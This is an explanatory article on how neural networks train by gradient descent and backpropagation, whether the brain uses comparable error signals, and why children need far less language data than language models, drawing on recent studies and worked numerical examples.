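# How brains and machine-learning systems learn, and whether training resembles evolution more than learning

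## What changes when a network trains, a brain learns or a species evolves?

In machine learning, programs take their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The main tool is the artificial neural network, a large mathematical function loosely based on nerve cells. Engineers choose the network's layout, and a training procedure then makes a great many small changes to the numbers inside it until the output suits the task. Researchers have compared training both to animal learning, which changes a brain during one lifetime, and to evolution, which changes a species' genes over many lifetimes. In all three, many small changes add up to something that copes better with its surroundings. The resemblance is harder to judge when one looks at exactly what changes and why.

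### How a network trains

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes the outputs of the units before it, multiplies each one by an adjustable number called a weight, or parameter, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. An image classifier takes in the brightness of pixels and produces a score for each label. A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless. Training normally changes only the weights, not the layout of the units.

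Moving them in a useful direction calls for a measure of how badly the network does on its task. That measure is the loss, and the standard way of lowering it is gradient descent. For each weight there is a slope: the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone went up a little. The full list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent changes every weight at once by the rule

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

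where the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose, for example, that a model has two weights, which start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3. It multiplies its input x by w₁ to get a middle value h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get its prediction. In the training example, x = 2 and the right answer is 5. Running the model forwards gives h = 1 and a prediction of 3, so the error (prediction minus answer) is −2. The loss, defined here as half the squared error, is 2.

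The slopes come from working backwards. At the output, the loss changes at a rate of −2 for each unit of increase in the prediction, which is just the error. The prediction rises by h = 1 for each unit of w₂, so the slope for w₂ is −2 × 1 = −2. Getting to w₁ takes one more step back. The prediction rises by w₂ = 3 for each unit of h, and h rises by x = 2 for each unit of w₁, so the slope for w₁ is −2 × 3 × 2 = −12. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update looks like this:

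| | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction | Error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Slope | −12 | −2 | | | |
| After | 0.62 | 3.02 | 3.74 | −1.26 | 0.79 |

A second update on the same example brings the prediction to about 4.22. The steps have to be small because the slope is accurate only close to the current weights. A learning rate of 0.1 would have moved the first prediction from 3 to 10.88, well past the answer, and raised the loss to about 17.

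The first weight moved six times as far as the second because, at these values, it had six times the influence on the error. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which internal parts caused an error, and so which to change. The backwards calculation that solved it here is called backpropagation. Any two weights whose product is 2.5 would give the right answer, and which pair training reaches depends on the starting weights. Large networks have vastly more freedom to reach the same answers with different weights.

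Backpropagation matters because it finds the slopes for all the weights with far less computation than testing each weight separately. Nudging each weight and running the model again would take 32 billion extra runs per update for a model with 32 billion weights. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) describes a forward pass that computes and stores the intermediate values, followed by one backward pass that calculates the slopes from the output towards the input, reusing earlier results. The computation required is roughly proportional to that of the forward pass, however many weights there are.

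Training sets contain too many examples to process at every step, so each update uses a small random batch and treats its average slope as an estimate of the average over all the data. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The estimate is noisy, and García Fernández and colleagues credit the noise with helping networks settle on weights that also work for new data. Most large models now use refinements of SGD that keep a running record of past slopes and adjust the step for each weight separately, but they follow the same principle shown in the table.

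### Pretraining, reward and the single session

Language models go through this procedure in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The right answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data and the amounts can be huge. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly released models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists 1.1 million updates for its 32-billion-weight model, each on a batch of 19.9 million tokens, for a total of about 22 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pretraining run for a model of similar size that took about 45 days,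 including restarts after crashes. Its token counts and batch size imply around ten updates a minute.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. In *K2-Horizon* the model acts in an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated customer, and a program scores the outcome. This score, or reward, covers the whole attempt, and the model gets no correct answer to copy. Gradient descent still updates the weights, raising the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored well and lowering it for those in attempts that scored badly. Backpropagation finds the slope for each weight as before. The stage is usually much shorter than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues took about 47 days for pretraining and its follow-up stages and about nine for everything after, including about five for the final reinforcement learning runs. They later continued the best of those runs for another three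 weeks, on far fewer chips.

After training, developers normally freeze the weights and release the model. Its behaviour can still improve within a session, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user might define three invented words and ask for a sentence using all three, and a good language model will use them correctly even though its weights haven't changed. This works because every earlier token in the session is part of the input to the next prediction. It is limited by how much text fits in that input (512,000 tokens for the larger models in *K2-Horizon*). A new session starts without the earlier text unless software has saved it and adds it to the input.

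Training and use are less separate than they were. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) covers methods that write information from a session back into the system. One method keeps updating parts of the model by next-token prediction while the model processes a long text. Most of the comparisons with biology assume the older arrangement, in which the weights are fixed before anyone uses the model.

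### How a brain learns

A nerve cell, or neuron, receives signals through branching fibres (dendrites) and, if its input is right, sends an electrical impulse down another fibre (the axon) to other cells. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) puts the number of neurons in a human brain at about 100 billion and describes them as some ten million times slower than a computer's switching elements. The brain makes up for this by running them all in parallel. The junction between two neurons is a synapse. An impulse that crosses a strong synapse has a large effect on the receiving cell, so the strength of a synapse is the nearest thing in a brain to a weight.

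Synaptic plasticity, the change in strength of the connections between neurons, is the main physical basis of learning. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the cells on both sides of it are repeatedly active together. Physiologists later found a similar effect, which they named long-term potentiation, in which a rapid burst of stimulation along a nerve pathway can strengthen its synapses for a long time. The opposite effect, long-term depression, weakens them. Much of the mechanism is known. As *Genetic Mechanisms of Experience-Dependent Neuronal Plasticity* explains, the receiving cell moves receptor molecules into or out of its membrane at the synapse, which makes it respond more or less strongly to the next signal.

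Later experiments showed that a synapse strengthens if the sending cell repeatedly fires just before the receiving cell, and weakens if it fires just after. The two cells must fire within milliseconds of each other, and the effect takes many pairings, so it doesn't easily explain how an animal learns from a single event a few seconds earlier. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, also points out that most of this evidence comes from slices of brain tissue in a dish, where the chemistry differs from that of a living animal. A more recent finding fits behaviour better. In the hippocampus, a region that handles memory and navigation, a long electrical discharge in a neuron's dendrites can strengthen every input that was active within several seconds of it. After a single pass through a place, the neuron may fire whenever the animal returns there. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*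 notes that we don't yet know whether this happens elsewhere in the brain. It also stresses that learning involves more than synapses, because neurons also grow and lose contacts, change how easily they fire, and can even switch the chemical they release.

Chemicals such as dopamine seem to provide part of the brain's measure of whether a change is an improvement. They spread through whole regions and appear to signal whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. García Fernández and colleagues describe a common model of how this broadcast could guide individual synapses. Recent activity leaves a temporary tag on a synapse, and when the chemical signal arrives, the synapse changes in proportion to the tag multiplied by the signal. If two synapses carry tags of 0.8 and 0.1, a better-than-expected outcome strengthens the first eight times as much as the second, and a worse-than-expected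 outcome weakens them in the same ratio. The tag records that a synapse was active, which is much cruder information than the slopes of −12 and −2 in the worked example, which measured each weight's own effect on the error. Etter doubts that broadcast signals do most of the credit assignment in the brain, and researchers dispute whether the brain has anything closer to backpropagation.

An animal also has no separate training phase, because it learns while it acts. A rat running a maze changes its synapses as it uses them. Sleep complicates this a little, since sleeping animals replay patterns of activity from the day and may be consolidating memories as they do. Etter notes, however, that the exact function of replay is unknown. Networks have trouble learning continuously. When developers train one on a new task, it usually loses part of what it could do before, a failure known as catastrophic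 forgetting.

### How a species evolves

Evolution by natural selection needs a population whose members differ, offspring that resemble their parents, and differences that affect how many offspring survive. In humans, the differences come from sexual reproduction, which reshuffles the gene variants that the parents already carry, and from mutation, which adds new ones. *Evidence for a transgenerational mutational signature from ionizing radiation exposure in humans* counted isolated new mutations in three groups of families and found averages of between 65 and 73 per generation, which is very few for a genome of about three billion letters. The count rose by one or two with each additional year of the father's age.

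These mutations are blind, meaning they do not arise because the child will need them. Many have no noticeable effect, and some cause disease. *The Effects of Assisted Reproductive Technologies on De Novo Mutations* notes that new mutations tend to be more harmful than variants a child inherits, because selection has had less chance to remove the harmful ones. Only mutations in eggs, sperm or the cells that produce them can reach the next generation, so a mutation that arises in a brain cell is not passed on.

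Selection changes the mix of variants in a population without improving any individual. Suppose a population reproduces by copying, and 1% of its members carry a variant that gives them 10% more surviving offspring than the rest. In the next generation about 1.1% carry it, and if the advantage holds, half the population does after about 48 generations. An advantage of 10% is large by natural standards. A new variant also begins in a single individual, so bad luck can wipe out even a very useful one before it spreads.

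The genome passes on instructions for making proteins and for controlling when and where cells make them. During development, these instructions produce a body, including a brain with a general layout, some reflexes and drives, and rules of plasticity. They do not include the synaptic strengths that a parent acquired, so the pups of a rat that has learned a maze must learn it again. Biologists have reported exceptions, in which a parent's experience leaves chemical marks that reach its young, but these fall far short of passing on a skill. Humans pass on a great deal of what they learn by teaching and writing, but each child still has to learn it afresh.

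García Fernández and colleagues define two ways that computer scientists combine evolution with learning in their programs. In Lamarckian schemes, improvements made during a lifetime go straight into the genome. In Baldwinian schemes, they help an individual survive and reproduce, but its offspring inherit only the original genes. Animals are close to the Baldwinian case. A trained network can pass on what it has learned directly, because its weights are a file that anyone can copy exactly. Separately trained versions of a network can also be merged, which is not possible with the synapses of two animals. The *K2-Horizon* team trained separate versions of its largest model for five kinds of work, then merged their weights into a single model in a few minutes and kept most of what each version had gained.

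### The three side by side

| | A network in training | A brain learning | A species evolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights of one network | Mainly the strengths of synapses in one brain | How common each gene variant is in a population |
| What drives the change | The slope of the loss, which comes from prediction errors or from reward | Activity at the synapse, together with chemical signals about outcomes | Differences in how many offspring survive |
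| Directed or blind | Directed: each weight moves by an amount calculated for it, with some noise | Partly directed; how precisely is in dispute | Blind mutation, followed by selection that is not random |
| How often | About ten updates a minute in one large pretraining run | Continually, over milliseconds to seconds, sometimes after one experience | Once a generation |
| What carries over | All the weights, to the next update and to every copy of the model; in-context learning is lost with the session | Lasting synaptic changes, until the animal dies | Genes, and little or nothing of what the parents learned |

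The columns do not settle whether training is more like learning or evolution. Like a brain, a network in training is a single individual whose connections change. But its training mostly happens before anyone uses it, and every copy starts from the result, much as every newborn animal starts from a genome. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) takes the likeness to evolution further and treats gradient descent as a form of selection, in which the random starting weights supply the variation and training amplifies the useful patterns among them. The two-weight model fits that description only loosely. Its weights started at arbitrary values and grew because growing lowered the loss, but nothing in it reproduced, and each weight moved by an amount calculated in advance from its effect on the error. Anyone who compares training to a biological process therefore has to say which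 process it resembles and in what respect.

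## Does the brain send error signals like those of backpropagation?

Gradient descent changes each weight by an amount calculated for that weight. Since at least 1989, researchers have debated whether a brain can adjust its synapses so precisely. That year, the biologist Francis Crick objected that backpropagation did not fit what neuroscientists knew of real neurons.

The difficulty is credit assignment, which is hardest for the parts of a network furthest from the output. In the two-weight model above, the prediction of 3 is too low when the answer is 5, but nobody supplies a right answer for the middle value h. Whether h should rise or fall depends on w₂. A higher h raises the prediction because w₂ is +3, but would lower it if w₂ were −3. A synapse in an early visual area of the brain may lie many connections away from the movement that went wrong, and the effect of strengthening it depends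 on all of those connections.

A brain could learn from less information, using only a broadcast signal such as dopamine. Mark Harnett, who led an experiment on mice described below, said in a March 2026 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that this kind of learning "works, but it's inefficient", because all the neurons get the same signal. Backpropagation gives each unit its own signal, with a sign and size that match the unit's effect on the outcome. Neuroscientists call such signals vectorized because together they form a vector, a list with one entry per neuron. The brain may have signals like these but compute them without backpropagation.

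### The objections

Backpropagation works out an error for each unit from the errors of the units after it:

error at a unit = slope of the unit's function × sum over later units of (weight to the later unit × error at the later unit)

The slope for a weight is then the error at the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit. In the two-weight model, backpropagation multiplied the output error by 3 on the way back to w₁.

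The 3 is w₂, the same weight that carried the signal forwards. A computer reads the number again. A synapse passes signals mainly in one direction, so a brain would need a second, backward connection of the same strength, and would have to keep the two equal as learning changed them. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) lists it among the well-known objections, along with the need for separate forward and backward passes.

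Backpropagation's separate forward and backward passes are a problem for the brain because the backward pass uses each unit's activity from the forward pass. A computer can store those values and take no new input until the backward pass is finished, but neurons receive new input constantly. If errors travelled back through the same cells, they would mix with that input, and by the time an error reached an early layer, the activity needed to use it would be gone.

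Errors also need a sign. An error of −2 calls for the opposite change from an error of +2, but a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero. In theory, this is the easiest objection to answer. A cell could signal the sign by firing faster or slower than its resting rate, or one group of cells could signal positive errors and another negative ones. The brain would still need some arrangement like this, which experimenters can look for.

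### Feedback alignment

Learning turned out not to require exact mirroring. In feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, errors travel back through fixed random weights. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) compares several learning rules and uses feedback alignment as a more plausible substitute for mirrored connections.

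The two-weight model shows how random feedback can work. If a fixed number b replaces w₂ in the backward calculation, and b is 1, the slope for w₁ is −2 × 1 × 2 = −4. That is a third of the true value but has the right sign, so the model still learns.

If b is −1, w₁ first changes in the wrong direction and the prediction gets worse, falling from 3 to about −6. But w₂ still updates using the true output error. Once w₁ is negative, w₂ starts to fall too, and eventually becomes negative. With small steps, the model settles at about w₁ = −2.83 and w₂ = −0.88, whose product is the required 2.5. The forward weight w₂ now has the same sign as the feedback weight b, so the feedback changes w₁ in the right direction. The method is named for this tendency of forward weights to align with the feedback weights.

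Feedback alignment removes only the need for mirrored weights. It still uses signed errors and sends them back in a separate pass. A variant, direct feedback alignment, sends the output error straight to each layer through a different random matrix, so no layer has to wait for another. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, explain why this variant loses accuracy. In backpropagation, the feedback to a layer depends on the weights after it and on the current activity of the units. A fixed matrix depends on neither, so the feedback it delivers doesn't match backpropagation's, and the mismatch grows with the number of layers between that layer and the output.

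### Predictive coding

Predictive coding deals with the storage problem. It began as a theory of the cortex in which neurons adjust their activity to reduce prediction errors. In the artificial version, each layer's activity predicts the activity of the next, and separate error neurons register the mismatch. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, describe how such a network learns. The input and the right answer are held fixed while the activities in between shift to minimise the total squared mismatch, known as the energy. The weights change only afterwards, and each change depends only on activity and errors in neighbouring layers.

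In the two-weight model, the input stays at 2 and the output at 5. The first weight predicts a middle value of 1, but h is free to move. The energy is

½(h − 1)² + ½(5 − 3h)²

and it is lowest at h = 1.6. This leaves a mismatch of 0.6 at the middle unit and 0.2 at the output. Multiplying each mismatch by the activity that feeds into it gives a change of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for w₁ and 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 for w₂, before scaling by the learning rate. The corresponding figures for backpropagation are 12 and 2. Both rules raise both weights, but by different amounts and in different proportions.

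The network doesn't have to store its activity while errors travel back, because activity and errors exist at the same time in different neurons. But the backward connection still has to mirror the forward one, because the output mismatch pulled h from 1 to 1.6 through w₂, the 3 in the energy. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this and suggest how the match could develop. Learning changes both connections by the same amount, so if old strengths slowly decay, the two will become alike.

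How closely predictive coding matches backpropagation depends on the network's shape. In the two-weight model, the energy after settling equals the loss divided by 1 + w₂², which is 10. Innocenti and colleagues proved that in networks much wider than they are deep, with suitably scaled weights and learning rates, this divisor approaches 1 and the weight changes become those of backpropagation. The relative difference shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. Their proof covers linear networks, whose units only add up their inputs, but experiments with other kinds gave similar results. They suggest that the brain, which is also much wider than it is deep, could compute backpropagation's slopes by purely local means.

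### Prospective configuration

Song and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same family of networks. They argue that the shift in activity before the weights change makes learning efficient, whereas earlier researchers had treated it as a nuisance and kept it tiny so that the network would copy backpropagation more closely. Under the principle that Song and colleagues call prospective configuration, neurons first move to the activity they should have after learning, and the weights then change to make that activity last.

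Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. A simplified version of the network has three weights. One leads from sight to a middle unit, and the other two lead from that unit to sound and smell. All three equal 1, so the network predicts 1 for both sound and smell, but the correct values are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

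Backpropagation lowers the sound weight and the shared weight from sight by equal amounts. It leaves the smell weight alone because the smell prediction was correct. But lowering the shared weight also weakens the expectation of salmon, so for small steps the smell prediction falls by half as much as the sound prediction. In the predictive coding version, the middle unit first settles at two-thirds. At that level the smell prediction would be too low, so the smell weight rises while the other two fall. The smell prediction now drops by only a seventh as much as the sound prediction.

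Reducing this interference could matter a good deal to an animal, which can't wait for a large batch of examples before it learns. In simulations by Song and colleagues, prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when the weights changed after every example, and it forgot less when training alternated between two tasks.

They also tested the idea on human behaviour. In an earlier experiment, people moved a stick towards a target while something deflected it, one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later they encountered the "blue" deflection on a red background, and this changed how they moved the next time the background was blue. A small network trained by backpropagation could not reproduce the effect. Without blue input, its units for the blue context were inactive, so the weights leading from them did not change. In the prospective network,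 the familiar deflection partly reactivated those units, so their weights did change.

This evidence is indirect, because other scientists had already explained the same behaviour with models in which the brain infers a hidden context from feedback, without any claim about synapses. It is also in tension with the later proof about wide networks. If the weight changes become those of backpropagation as networks get wider, the advantages over backpropagation should disappear too. Rafal Bogacz co-wrote both papers, so this is more a question of which conditions hold in a real cortex than a dispute between rival groups.

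### Can these rules train large networks?

Any learning rule the brain uses must work across many layers of neurons, so a rule's performance on hard tasks is relevant. Lin and colleagues compared several rules on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Training rule | 4-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 32-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 32-layer network, CIFAR-100 |
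|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 81.4 | 92.2 | 68.0 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 71.6 | 60.6 | 15.2 |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | 78.6 | 81.5 | 50.5 |

The larger network improves the results of backpropagation but worsens those of direct feedback alignment. Lin and colleagues devised the nonlinear version, which attaches a small extra network to each layer, trains it to imitate everything after that layer, and takes the feedback from it. This recovers much of the lost accuracy, but each extra network has two layers of weights and learns by gradient descent, so the original problem recurs on a smaller scale.

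Predictive coding has come closer. In June 2026, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer network on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23% of test images, against 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. Training took 18 days on one graphics processor, compared with 36 hours for backpropagation, because the network's activities had to settle repeatedly at every step.

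This success supports the idea that local rules can imitate backpropagation, but it gives much less support to prospective configuration. Kerjan and colleagues nudged the output slightly towards the right answer, let the network settle, then nudged it slightly away and compared the two states. They did not hold the output at the answer itself. The smaller the nudge, the closer the weight changes come to backpropagation's. Song and colleagues regard such weak supervision as unrealistic, because it suppresses the shift in activity that they consider useful. The largest image task they tested was CIFAR-10.

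In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of training methods, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) report that no other method yet matches backpropagation and its close relatives at the largest scales. The ImageNet network has tens of millions of weights, while the language model described earlier has 32 billion. Al Mubasher and Awad attribute part of the gap to hardware, since today's processors handle large blocks of uniform arithmetic well but scattered local updates poorly. Neurons don't have that limitation, so a rule that is slow on a graphics processor may still be practical in a brain.

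In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) simulate two kinds of cortical cell, one that represents things and one that signals errors, and link them according to connections measured in the visual cortex of macaques. The model learns continuously, without separate passes, and approximates backpropagation across many brain areas. In their simulations, rival models that compute errors inside dendrites failed with more than two areas.

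Researchers have found some evidence for error cells by recording responses to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli in humans, monkeys, mice and birds. But the model's error cells have linear outputs, which can go below zero in the equations, so the problem of sign remains. Max and colleagues have shown that a cortex could run something close to backpropagation, but experiments are needed to determine whether one does.

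### Opposite signals in the dendrites of mice

Teaching signals are hard to find in a living brain because nobody knows how a particular neuron affects a particular skill, and therefore what signal it should receive. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this problem by deciding themselves how each neuron would affect the task. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the figures below come from the January 2025 preprint.

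The team chose eight or ten neurons in the retrosplenial cortex of each of six mice and divided them at random into two groups. A fluorescent protein made the neurons' activity visible under a microscope, and a computer used that activity to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water.

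The researchers set the target so that a mouse would reach it about half the time by chance. Success averaged 63% over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. Performance improved mainly because the unhelpful group became less active, while the helpful group maintained its activity.

The neurons were pyramidal cells, which receive much of their sensory input near the cell body and much of their feedback on a long dendrite that reaches towards the surface of the brain. The team recorded from both ends of this dendrite, using the lower end as a stand-in for the cell body. The two ends are usually active together, so the team fitted a line that predicted the size of each upper response from the lower one, and studied the deviations. A response above the line counted as amplified and one below it as attenuated. Such a deviation can be positive or negative without any neuron firing at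 a negative rate.

A broadcast signal would have pushed the deviations the same way in both groups, but they moved in opposite directions. While the pattern was turning towards the target, the average deviation was 0.005 standard deviations in the helpful group and −0.14 in the unhelpful one. While it was turning away, the averages were −0.10 and 0.05. These differences are small, but they appeared in all six mice and remained when the team looked only at neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations. A classifier using only the deviations from the last two seconds before a trial's outcome also distinguished successes from failures 57% of the time, against 49% with shuffled data.

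To test whether learning depends on these signals, the team used light to switch on inhibitory cells that suppress the upper dendrites in a second set of mice. The difference between the groups disappeared. Late in training, these mice succeeded in 56% of trials, which was not reliably better than chance. But in separate recordings, the intervention also cut the rate of activity at the cell body by almost four-fifths. The researchers recalibrated the display with the light on to keep the target within reach, but a cortex with so little activity might learn badly for other reasons.

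The signals also differed from those of textbook backpropagation because they followed the change in the error, not its size. If the pattern stopped 60 degrees short of the target and stayed there, backpropagation would keep sending a large error to every neuron controlling it, while a signal that follows the change would drop to zero. Francioni and colleagues note that their results might also fit target propagation, a method that gives each neuron a target for its activity instead of a slope. They leave open where the signals come from, and whether the signals change synapses or only help steer the neuron's activity at the time.

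Another reason not to read the result as backpropagation is that the link between each neuron and the screen existed only in the researchers' computer, so no backward connection in the brain could have mirrored it. The brain must have learned each neuron's effect from experience with the screen. The chosen neurons also controlled the screen directly, so the experiment did not test the hardest part of credit assignment, which is passing an error back through several layers.

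### Model gradients and human brain responses

*Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) looked for that layered pattern across the human visual system. If the cortex runs a version of backpropagation, the errors should appear as brain activity. A wave of responses to an image should travel up from the early visual areas, and then a wave of errors should travel back down.

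The researchers used existing brain recordings from eight people who each saw 10,000 photographs in an fMRI scanner, which shows where activity occurs, and four people who saw 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which shows when. They ran the images through DINOv3, a vision model that trains without labels, and collected the activity of each of its 12 layers and the gradient that backpropagation computed there. They then fitted a linear formula to predict brain responses from these measurements and tested it on images left out of the fit.

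The gradients predicted brain responses, and adding them to forward activity improved the predictions. The improvement was largest in higher visual areas and between about 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. But the gradients did not match brain areas in the expected order. For forward activity, deeper layers of the model tended to match areas further from the primary visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.35. If errors came back down through the same hierarchy, each layer's gradient should match roughly the same area as its activity. Instead, the correlation for gradients was −0.27, so the gradients of deep layers tended to match early areas. The timing did not fit either. Forward layers reached their best match one after another, from shallow to deep, while the gradients of all the layers peaked together, at the same time as the last forward layer.

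Viewing photographs is a weak test of learning, whatever the result. The people in the scanner had to recognise pictures they had seen before, but nobody was training their vision towards a known goal, as the experimenters did with the mice. The gradients came from DINOv3's loss, which measures how far two versions of the model disagree about an image, so a brain that used backpropagation to reduce some other loss would produce different errors. The gradients may also predict brain activity even if the brain doesn't use backpropagation, for example because images that are hard for the model are also complex or surprising to people.

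The negative finding also has limits. Both correlations are modest, and fMRI and MEG pool the activity of many neurons. In the mice, neurons with opposite signals lay side by side, so a pooled measurement could have averaged out such signals. The study does count against the simple idea that errors travel back down the visual system in a detectable wave, since the same recordings did show the wave going up.

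A resemblance between a trained network and a brain also doesn't identify the brain's learning rule, because a network can resemble the brain without any training. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, networks with random weights matched the human primary visual cortex better than networks trained by backpropagation did.

The mouse experiment is therefore the best evidence that brains and networks learn in partly similar ways. In at least one region, neurons with opposite effects on a task receive opposite signals, which can guide learning more precisely than a reward signal broadcast to every neuron. The experiment does not show which algorithm the brain uses, because backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and target propagation all deliver a separate signal to each neuron. To distinguish between them, experimenters would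 need a task in which errors must pass through several brain areas. They would also need to see whether activity reaches its new pattern before the synapses change, as prospective configuration requires, or only afterwards.

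## Why do people need less data than language models?

Language models learn from far more text than any child hears, even though backpropagation gives every weight its own error signal, which is at least as precise as anything researchers have found in a brain. So the precision of these signals can't be the only thing that determines how much experience a learner needs.

### The size of the gap

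*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) estimates that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month, and takes 30 to 40 million as a rough upper limit by age three. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives about 50 million by age five, when children handle grammar much as adults do. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million by age 13 (plausible range 50 to 200 million), and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses 350 million by college age. These are rough figures from different researchers, and some families talk far more than others.

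For comparison, the K2-Horizon pretraining run described earlier used about 22 trillion tokens. *Reading Without a Reader* assumes 1.3 tokens per word, so that is about 17 trillion words.

| Age | Words heard | How many times more the model read |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (upper limit) | 40 million | 420,000 |
| 5 | 50 million | 340,000 |
| 13 | 100 million | 170,000 |
| College age | 350 million | 48,000 |

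At a million words a month, a child would need 1.4 million years to catch up.

These ratios exaggerate how much text a model needs to learn a language, because the same training also teaches it facts, computer code and specialist subjects that no five-year-old knows. Comparing grammar alone is fairer, and the usual test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In *Reading Without a Reader*, a model with 410 million weights reached 80.5% after about 230 billion words. A model called GPT-BERT reached 81% with 10 million words, repeated several times during training. So for grammar, most of the gap came from how people had been building models, and a better design removed it.

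### Training on a child's share of text

GPT-BERT came out of the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that the rules also cap total reading at ten times those amounts, so a model can go through its text ten times. Bazin and colleagues point out that an infant hears its input only once.

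Trained on 100 million words, GPT-BERT scored 86% on BLiMP. Individual people score around 90%, and their pooled answers reach 96%. The 2026 competition had not raised the record by 6 May, when *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reported that the best English score on the leaderboard was 80.75%. Scores from different years are only roughly comparable, because the organisers have rewritten the evaluation software since GPT-BERT's result.

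Small models capture much less about the everyday world. EWoK, another BabyLM test, measures this knowledge with a similar choice between alternatives. A model in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) held the top EWoK score in the 100-million-word track at 59.54%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

These models also fail on some of the grammar that interests linguists most. English speakers turn "The boy who is hungry is waiting" into "Is the boy who is hungry waiting?" by moving the "is" that belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first "is" would say "Is the boy who hungry is waiting?" Short questions such as "Is the boy waiting?" fit both rules, yet children settle on the right one. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on transcripts of conversations with children tend to follow word order instead. On a separate test of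 question formation, models scored barely above chance, and increasing the training data from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help.

### Senses, choices and teachers

Children have much more than words to learn from. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos recorded from children aged 6 to 36 months. As the amount of text grew, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but their meaning and world knowledge improved more slowly than those of models trained on synthetic text. We would expect this if parents talk about things in view, which the transcripts leave out. But the datasets are also small. Even after pooling the children's data, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) had only 4.67 million words, a fraction of what a child hears.

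Adding pictures has so far not helped language models, though it should if the missing senses are the problem. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the only new model in the image-and-text track averaged 49.0 on the language tests, while a plain GPT-2, an older design that learns only to predict the next word, averaged 55.4 after training on text alone. The organisers suspect this is partly because entrants had to use image features from a separate, fixed vision model. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for handling a cup while someone names it. But sight can't be the whole explanation, since children who are blind from birth also learn to talk.

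Children also influence what they learn from. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) collects evidence that infants prefer faces and voices and look longest at sequences that are neither too simple nor too complex. Older children try things out to settle what they are unsure of. Acting on the world can help them distinguish causes from coincidences that they couldn't tell apart by watching.

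BabyLM partly tests whether choosing one's own data helps. Many entrants have sorted the training text from easy to hard, for example by sentence length, without consistent gains. Using the model's current errors to guide training has worked better. The 2025 winner on language tests in the 10-million-word track trained its model to fill in hidden words, concentrating on those the model predicted poorly. It averaged 58.3, against 57.3 for the best version of GPT-BERT. That gain is tiny compared with the difference in how much data people and models need. Acting does not guarantee efficient learning either. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning often takes huge numbers of attempts to learn simple tasks.

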